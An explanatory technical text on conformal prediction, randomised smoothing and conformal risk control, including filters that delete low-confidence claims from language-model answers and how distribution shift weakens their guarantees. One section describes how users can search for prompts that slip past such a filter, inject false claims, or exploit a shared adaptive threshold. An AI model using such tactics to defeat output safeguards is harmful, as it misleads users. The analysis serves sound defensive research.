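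Full conformal prediction requires one round of training for every candidate label of every new image. For ImageNet, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu estimate that this takes about 500 seconds per image, even when only the last layer is retrained. They reduced this to about 0.03 seconds by first discarding unlikely labels with a quick conformal step, which uses 0.5 percentage points of the permitted miss rate, and then updating the last layer with a fast formula. The typical set was about 10 per cent smaller than with split conformal prediction, but the average size was about the same because uncertain images got larger sets. The formula only approximates retraining, so the formal guarantee no longer holds, although they found negligible differences from exact versions.

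Full conformal prediction also lacks the Beta guarantee for a single data set. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score for which, at a 90 per cent target, close to a tenth of large data sets give no coverage on future inputs. Coverage on the other data sets is high enough that the average still meets the target.

### A useless classifier still gets its coverage

The rank argument does not require an accurate classifier. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a method can trivially reach any coverage by always outputting every label. A bad classifier leads to prediction sets that contain nearly every label.

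Zhang and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on random labels, so its outputs for a new photograph carry no information about the true class. If all 1,000 classes are equally common, a prediction set built from those outputs contains the true class with a probability equal to the set's size divided by 1,000. Sets with 90 per cent coverage must therefore contain 900 labels on average. The coverage guarantee holds for this network, but it is worthless because the sets are so large.

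If a classifier's accuracy exceeds the coverage of its prediction sets, some of those sets must be empty. Suppose an MNIST network is right on 98 per cent of new digits, and its sets have exactly 90 per cent coverage. On at least 8 per cent of digits, the correct label has the highest probability but still falls below the threshold, so every other label does too and the set is empty. Setting the coverage target above the network's accuracy avoids forcing empty sets.

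Engineers can also change the score without losing the guarantee. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares several scores and selection rules on ImageNet with a 95 per cent target. All reached the target, but they differed in average set size and in how many sets contained more than one label.

### Good coverage on average, poor coverage for some

Prediction sets with 90 per cent coverage overall can have 95 per cent coverage on nine tenths of inputs and 45 per cent on the rest, since 0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0.45 = 0.90. More calibration data would not correct this imbalance, because a single threshold applies to both groups.

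*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95 per cent of all patients even if they are wrong for every patient under 25.

Patients would prefer *conditional coverage*, meaning at least 90 per cent coverage at each possible input x, averaged only over the data and the true answers that can occur at x. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can usefully guarantee this for every distribution when the inputs vary continuously.

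Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that also covers sets of labels. Suppose a method guaranteed 90 per cent coverage at each input, whatever the distribution. Let P be the true distribution. Choose any image x, say a particular photograph of a husky, and any label, say "toaster". Because inputs vary continuously, the exact image x has probability zero under P.

1. Define a second distribution P′ that returns x with the label "toaster" one time in a billion, and otherwise draws from P.
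2. Under P′, the image x always has the label "toaster". The method must therefore include "toaster" in its set for x with probability at least 0.9, over calibration sets drawn from P′.
3. A calibration set of 1,000 images from P′ contains the planted example with probability at most one in a million. Otherwise it looks exactly like a calibration set from P. So the method must also include "toaster" with probability at least 0.899999 when the data come from P.
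4. The planted example can be made as rare as we like, so the probability under P is at least 0.9.

The same argument works for every label, so with 1,000 classes, the average set for x must contain at least 900 labels, as many as for the useless classifier. Guarding against every P′ makes the sets uninformative even when P is simple. Gastpar and colleagues' proof about generalisation bounds uses the same idea, that the available data cannot distinguish between different possible truths about inputs outside the sample.

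The proof also works approximately for any digital image far too rare to appear in the calibration set, even though digital images have finitely many possible pixel values and so do not vary continuously. A method can avoid the theorem's limit by assuming that label probabilities change smoothly between similar inputs, but its guarantee is then only as reliable as that assumption.

### Thresholds for groups and classes

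A weaker aim is to guarantee coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however the group is defined. A sufficiently high overall target achieves this. If the sets miss at most 1 per cent of all inputs, they miss at most 10 per cent of any such group, even if every miss falls in that group. Guaranteeing 90 per cent coverage in every such group therefore requires sets about as large as those for 99 per cent coverage overall. For a target of 95 per cent in each group, the overall target would be 99.5 per cent.

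Barber and colleagues prove that, for numerical predictions, no method can do essentially better than this high overall target if it must protect every possible group, because there are too many groups. They measure this by VC dimension, which also appears in the classical bounds for networks. Their method gives nearly the best ranges of its kind when the family of groups has a small VC dimension compared with the number of calibration examples in a group. The high overall target is again essentially the best available when the VC dimension, in their slightly stricter sense, is at least 2n + 2 and the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data.

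For example, a group might consist of all images within some distance of a given image. In d dimensions, the family of such groups has VC dimension d + 1. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so the VC dimension is 3,073, which exceeds the limit of 2,002 for 1,000 calibration examples. So 1,000 examples are too few for a useful guarantee of coverage among images similar to a given one, if similarity means distance between pixels.

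Coverage is much easier to guarantee within a few separate groups fixed in advance. The engineer sorts the calibration examples by group, computes a threshold for each group, and uses the threshold for the new input's group. The rank argument then applies within each group. Ten groups of equal size would each get 100 of the 1,000 calibration examples, so coverage within a group would have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points instead of 0.95. Restoring the original precision in every group would take 10,000 calibration examples in total.

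Conformal prediction can also guarantee coverage separately for each true class. The class of a new image is unknown, so the method tests each candidate label against only the calibration images of that class. At a 90 per cent target, a class with fewer than nine calibration images must have its label included in every set. With 1,000 calibration images spread evenly over 1,000 classes, every set would contain every label.

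Setting a separate threshold for each class takes at least nine calibration images per class, or 9,000 in total. With nine, each threshold is the largest of the nine scores, and coverage would be below 80 per cent in about 13 per cent of classes. With 100 images per class, coverage would vary much less between classes, but calibration would need 100,000 labels, twice as many as in the whole ImageNet validation set.

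Rare classes make this even harder, because collecting nine examples of a rare plant may mean labelling many thousands of common ones. A recent compromise is *macro-coverage*, the plain average of the coverage in each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees*, show how to guarantee it for finite samples by weighting calibration examples according to their labels. A method can no longer reach its target by covering only the common classes well, but individual classes may still have poor coverage.

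Where conditional coverage cannot be guaranteed, engineers can still measure how far it falls short. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls such measurements essential for any method that guarantees only marginal coverage. They also require labelled examples, and they can reveal failures only in groups that someone chooses to examine or that a diagnostic model finds.

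### Randomised smoothing

A guarantee for a particular image is possible if it covers the prediction's stability rather than its correctness. *Randomised smoothing* gives such a guarantee against small changes to the image, including changes chosen by an attacker. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image x and returns the class that f is most likely to predict for the noisy image.

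Let p be the probability of this most likely class. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if p is above one half, g gives the same answer for every image within a distance

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution.

A small change to x can alter f's answer completely, but it can barely change the distribution of noisy images on which g relies, as *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains. The exact limit is that Φ⁻¹(p) falls by at most t/σ when the image moves by a distance t, a fact that *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) also uses. Φ⁻¹(p) starts at r/σ and equals zero when p is one half, so the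 class keeps its majority for any move shorter than r.

For example, if σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 · 2.33, or about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value from black to white without altering the answer. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, each can change by only about 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

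Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so researchers classify many noisy copies of the image and use a lower confidence limit on p. The certificate can therefore fail with a small probability, which comes from the random noise and not the choice of images. Unlike a conformal guarantee, the certificate does not require the image to resemble any earlier data. It also holds for any base classifier, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes, so the network's size does not matter here either.

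The sampling takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image. Certifying all 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p at 99.9 per cent confidence is 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ. More noise would extend the radius but would also make the images harder to classify.

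The certificate does not show that the answer is correct. A classifier that labels every image a toaster gives the same answer for all noisy copies of an image, so it gets the largest possible radius everywhere, although it is nearly always wrong. If a smoothed classifier mistakes a husky for a malamute, the certificate may guarantee that it will make the same mistake for all nearby images.

Measuring how often an answer is both correct and stable requires labels. Mustafa and colleagues count an error whenever the smoothed classifier gives the wrong label or its certified radius is too small. They put the training-set rate of these errors into a PAC-Bayes bound, which gives an upper limit on how often a new image will be misclassified or could be perturbed so that it is. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they obtained the first nonvacuous bounds of this kind for stochastic networks. Counting the same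 errors on held-out images would give a limit for a single network with fixed weights.

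## Risk control for language-model answers, and what changed data do to it

A prediction set lists the labels that might be right. A language model has too many possible answers for such a list to be useful, so engineers instead limit what the system asserts. It can delete the claims with the lowest confidence scores or decline to answer. In either case, engineers can use calibration data to choose a threshold that keeps the expected error below a target.

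### A threshold for expected loss

Suppose a system splits each answer into claims, scores every claim, and deletes those scoring below a threshold λ. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose λ for any loss that has a maximum value B and never rises as λ increases. One such loss is 1 if the filtered answer contains a false claim and 0 otherwise, since raising λ only removes claims and so cannot introduce a false one.

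Let R̂(λ) be the average loss on n calibration prompts. The rule picks the lowest λ for which

(n·R̂(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 500 calibration prompts, a target α of 5 per cent and B = 1, the total calibration loss may be at most 0.05 · 501 − 1 = 24.05. That is an average of 4.81 per cent, so the filter may fail on at most 24 of the 500 prompts.

The proof extends the rank argument for prediction sets. If we knew the losses on all 501 prompts, including the new one, we could choose the lowest threshold at which the average loss was at most 5 per cent. The new prompt is equally likely to be any of the 501, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most 5 per cent. The actual rule uses the worst possible loss, B, for the new prompt, so its threshold is at least as high. Raising the threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss remains at most 5 per cent.

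The rule is also at most slightly too cautious. If the prompts are independent and the losses don't jump at predictable thresholds, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which is 4.6 per cent here.

### Filtering GPT-4's answers

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, tested a filter of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4. They took 50 prompts from each of three data sets: requests for short biographies, questions that people had typed into Google, and mathematics problems. The procedure was as follows:

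1. GPT-4 answers the prompt and splits its answer into claims.
2. It writes five more answers to the same prompt. A claim scores higher the more of them support it.
3. For each calibration prompt, find the lowest threshold at and above which the filter leaves only correct claims.
4. Sort these thresholds and choose one by rank, as in split conformal prediction.
5. For a new prompt, delete the claims that score below the chosen threshold. GPT-4 then merges the rest into a text.

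The researchers themselves judged the claims, using Google, because they had found many errors in crowdworkers' labels from earlier studies. They accepted factual and subjective claims and rejected false and unverifiable ones.

| Task | Fully correct answers before filtering (%) | After filtering (%) | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25 | about 80 | about half |
| Google questions | about 78 | about 93 | about a quarter |
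| Mathematics | about 75 | about 90 | about a tenth |

In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit i and got i⁻²⁵ wrong. The filter removed that step and the wrong total but kept the other two powers, leaving the user one step to finish. From one athlete's biography it removed every claim, and the reply only recommended a search engine.

To check the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split each set of 50 prompts into halves for calibration and testing. Factuality matched the target on average, but varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. At an 80 per cent target, the choice of 25 calibration prompts would by itself produce a standard deviation of 7.6 points.

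The guarantee also assumes that merging the claims neither adds nor removes any. It treats each claim separately, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this suits biographies better than reasoning, where a step needs support from earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining steps to form a coherent argument, but its guarantee assumes we know which steps depend on which, and this information may be unavailable in practice.

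### Errors among the answers actually given

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success in these experiments. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters for models that receive a reference text along with the question. They again used biographies, mathematics problems and Google questions, with several families of open models. Another language model, gpt-5-nano, served as the judge, and the researchers compared its labels with human ones.

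At high factuality targets, the filters kept few of the true claims and often returned nothing. Larger models did not reliably give better confidence scores. A small verifier with 184 million weights, which checks whether the reference text supports a claim, performed about as well as far larger language models. Chen and colleagues report that it uses over 100 times less computation, but their own figures for processing 2,000 tokens imply about 30 times less than gpt-oss-20b.

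They therefore also measured factuality among non-empty answers. Suppose a filter reaches 90 per cent factuality, with empty answers counted as factual, but returns nothing for 60 per cent of prompts. Of every 100 prompts, 30 get a correct, non-empty answer and 10 get a wrong one, so a quarter of the non-empty answers contain an error. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for image descriptions, limits the expected share of false claims among those retained, but it also counts that share as zero when no claims remain.

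The same problem arises when a model declines to answer. If it answers 200 of 1,000 prompts and gets 40 wrong, its error rate is 4 per cent over all prompts and 20 per cent over the answers given. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) controls the second rate with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and α, the target error rate, for no answer. The average loss is at most α exactly when the error rate among the answers given is at most α. With a 5 per cent target, the average loss in the example is (40 + 800 · 0.05)/1,000, or 8 per cent, so the threshold fails.

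This loss can increase as the threshold rises. If the threshold passes the confidence of a right answer, the loss on that prompt rises from 0 to α. The share of false claims can also increase. If an answer has one true claim with a low score and one false claim with a high score, deleting the true one raises the false share from a half to 1. When a loss can increase like this, the last step in the proof of conformal risk control fails, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

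### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, had already given a method that works for such losses. It treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test:

1. Before seeing the calibration data, list N candidate thresholds.
2. For each one, suppose that its true risk is above α, and calculate a p-value. This is an upper limit on the probability of a calibration loss as low as the observed one if the supposition were true.
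3. Accept the thresholds whose p-values are at most δ/N.
4. Use any accepted threshold, for instance the one that keeps the most claims. If there are none, the method gives no guarantee.

By the union bound, the probability of accepting any threshold whose risk is above α is at most δ.

One can also test the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, usually from strictest to most lenient, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the whole of δ instead of δ/N, because a bad threshold can be accepted only if the first bad one in the order passes its test.

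For 500 prompts, a 5 per cent target and a loss of 0 or 1, exact binomial p-values give the following comparison with δ = 0.1:

| Method | Failures allowed in 500 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 24 | expected failure rate at most 5%, averaged over calibration sets |
| Learn then Test, fixed order | 18 | failure rate at most 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets |
| Learn then Test, δ divided among 100 thresholds | 10 | failure rate at most 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets |

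With the 24-failure rule and no tied scores, about 47 per cent of calibration sets lead to a true failure rate above 5 per cent. An engineer who calibrates once and keeps the threshold has good reason to prefer Learn then Test, even though it deletes more claims.

Other methods keep the average guarantee for losses that can rise as the threshold increases. One replaces the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any higher one, then applies the ordinary rule. This is valid but often very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares it with making the same change to the average loss instead of to each example's loss, which is less cautious but has a guarantee only in the limit of large samples.

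Angelopoulos proves that choosing the lowest passing threshold keeps the expected loss at most β above the target, where β is small if removing one calibration example hardly changes the result. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90 per cent accuracy among the answers given, resampling the calibration data gave an estimate for β of about 0.006. Nobody has proved that this estimate is high enough. Accuracy was just below the target without a correction for β and just above it with one, while Learn then Test was much more conservative. Without the correction, the error among the answers given can exceed the target by β divided by the share of images answered. The paper's formula omits this division. If the model answered only a tenth of the images, a β of 0.006 would allow the error to exceed the target by 6 percentage points.

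Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, report a similar comparison for medical questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo had written the answers, GPT-4o had split them into claims, and each claim had been labelled by checking it against reference answers. Over 25 random splits, their method kept the average share of false claims at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the more cautious methods. These measured results are better evidence here than their theorem, because the theorem requires a loss that changes smoothly with the threshold, and the share of false claims in a short answer jumps whenever the filter deletes a claim.

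### When the prompts change

All these guarantees assume that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculate how much coverage can suffer otherwise. They use the *total variation distance* between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions give to any one event. For conformal prediction with a 1 − α target,

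coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) · Σ d(S, Sⁱ)

where S is the list of all n + 1 scores, Sⁱ is the list after calibration example i has swapped places with the new example, and d is the total variation distance. If the examples are independent, d(S, Sⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example i and the new one.

When all the calibration data come from one distribution and only the new example comes from another, a direct argument removes the factor of two. If the distribution of one independent example shifts by a distance d, the probability of any event, including a failure, changes by at most d. Suppose a filter with a 95 per cent target fails on every prompt in a language missing from the calibration data, and a tenth of new prompts are in that language. The distance is 0.1, and the success rate falls from 95 to 85.5 per cent, close to the bound's lower limit of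 85 per cent.

The bound depends on the scores, not the prompts, so a change of topic does not weaken it if the score distribution stays the same. But measuring the distance between the old and new score distributions requires labelled examples from the new conditions, and an engineer with enough of them could recalibrate instead.

To test a change of model, Chen and colleagues filtered answers from small open models with thresholds calibrated on 50 of Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 examples. Factuality often fell below high targets, and it dropped most in mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target but deleted many more true claims, and their results differed with another open model.

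### Weighting the calibration data

Barber and colleagues reduce the loss of coverage by giving more weight to calibration examples that probably resemble the new one. If conditions drift gradually, the weights can shrink by a constant factor with each step back in time. On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90 per cent target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. The engineer must choose the weights in advance but needs only a rough idea of how the data change. If nothing has changed, the weights do not reduce coverage, but they lower the effective number of examples and so tend to widen the prediction sets. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applies the same idea to losses other than miscoverage.

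Tibshirani and colleagues had proposed more exact weights in 2019, equal to the probability of each calibration example's input in the new conditions divided by its probability in the old ones. Suppose 90 per cent of calibration prompts concern history and 10 per cent medicine, and a filter fails on 2 per cent of history prompts and 20 per cent of medical ones. The average failure rate is 3.8 per cent, which passes the 4.81 per cent test. If users then ask about the two subjects equally often, the failure rate rises to 11 per cent. Giving medical prompts a weight of 5 and history prompts a weight of 5/9 would show the higher rate before the filter went into use.

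This method requires the ratio of the two probabilities, or a very accurate estimate of it. The ratio is easy to find for two subjects but hard for whole prompts. The method also assumes that the probability of each outcome for a given input stays the same, so it does not cover a new version of the language model that makes different mistakes on the same questions. No weight can correct for a kind of prompt that never occurs in the calibration data.

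### Adjusting the threshold during use

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do not try to model the change. Their method raises or lowers the nominal miss rate aₜ after each prediction:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ·(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the nominal rate by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes offset one miss. If the nominal rate falls below zero, the prediction set includes every possible answer, and a claim filter would delete every claim.

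The nominal rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the steps therefore shows that, for any sequence of data, the average error over T predictions differs from α by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γT)

With a₁ = 0.1, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 predictions, the average error could be as high as 28 per cent. It takes about 18,000 predictions to guarantee an average error within 1 percentage point of the target.

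The average error rate can also meet its target despite long runs of mistakes. If the nominal rate is 0.1 when conditions suddenly change, the method can make 23 mistakes in a row before it starts to include every answer. A long period of excessive caution afterwards would bring the average back to 10 per cent.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They measured coverage over periods of 500 trading days and showed results for four stocks on which a fixed nominal rate clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed as close to 90 per cent as the share of heads would in independent flips of a coin with a 90 per cent chance of heads.

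A later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods, but these bound coverage only if the miss rate varies smoothly with the nominal rate. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), a related method that updates the threshold directly with suitably shrinking steps keeps the long-run guarantee for bounded scores. The threshold also converges to the correct value if the data are independent draws from one distribution.

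All these updates depend on knowing whether the last prediction was right. A stock's volatility is known the next day, but somebody has to check a biography claim by claim. An engineer who can check only some answers should choose them at random, since user complaints would give a biased sample of the errors.

### Users who look for failures

A guarantee calibrated on ordinary prompts remains true for those prompts, but it does not cover prompts that a user chooses to cause errors. If a filter fails on 5 per cent of ordinary prompts, a user needs little skill to find one that gets past it, because 100 independent attempts produce at least one failure with a probability of 99.4 per cent. The user can then send that prompt again or publish it, and the guarantee does not limit the failure rate for people who use the published prompt.

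Chen and colleagues simulated misleading content by replacing 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the true claims in test answers with plausible false ones written by gpt-5-nano. Factuality dropped sharply as this share rose. Adding enough false claims of the same kind to the calibration data brought factuality back to the target, but the filter then returned many more empty answers. With too few false claims in the calibration data, factuality stayed far below the target. An engineer would not know the right share in advance, and attackers could switch to a different kind of falsehood.

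The long-run guarantee of Gibbs and Candès holds even against an attacker, because it covers every possible sequence of data. But the method maintains its average error rate by making its threshold stricter after each failure. If all users share one threshold, an attacker who causes many failures can make the system delete most of the content in everyone else's answers. The attacker can also concentrate the permitted errors on the prompts where they do the most harm.

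### Outputs that change later inputs

A system's own answers can also change the data. In a conversation, a user's next question depends on the last answer, so an engineer cannot treat the questions as exchangeable. Treating each whole conversation as one example avoids this problem if the conversations are independent. However, changing the threshold would change the answers and therefore the later questions, so the engineer has to collect separate conversations for every threshold tested.

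Prinster and colleagues study a case in which the change is easier to calculate. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in a given situation. The system starts with a policy π₀ whose risk is known to be acceptable, and training produces a new policy π that should work better but might be unsafe. Both sets of probabilities are available, so the system can calculate exactly how the change of policy alters the distribution of actions. The method limits the new policy to probabilities proportional to

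min( π(a|x), b·π₀(a|x) )

for action a in situation x. A small b keeps the system close to the safe policy, and a large b lets it follow the new one.

Suppose the safe policy chooses action A 90 per cent of the time and action B 10 per cent, while the new policy chooses A 20 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent. With b = 2, both actions get the value 0.2, so the limited policy chooses each half the time. If A never causes harm and B causes harm in 10 per cent of cases, the risk is 1 per cent under the safe policy, 5 per cent under the limited policy and 8 per cent under the new policy. To choose b without knowing these risks, the method reweights the losses observed under earlier policies and adds a worst-case allowance for the next action. It starts with a small b and increases it until the estimated risk would exceed the target.

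In one experiment, a language model with 14 million weights proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on molecule design, and learned from the results over several rounds. Without risk control, more than 80 per cent of its proposals soon violated the constraints. The method kept the violation rate near the chosen target. Targets above 60 per cent slightly improved the best results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid sequences. A failure rate that high may be acceptable in a computer search, but not in medical advice.

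The guarantee again holds on average over situations and calibration data, up to a small added term that depends on how stable the choice of b is. It applies to exact weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations. It also assumes that the system's actions do not change the distribution of situations it encounters. A chatbot whose advice changes what people ask next would violate that assumption, even if engineers knew the probability of every answer it could give.
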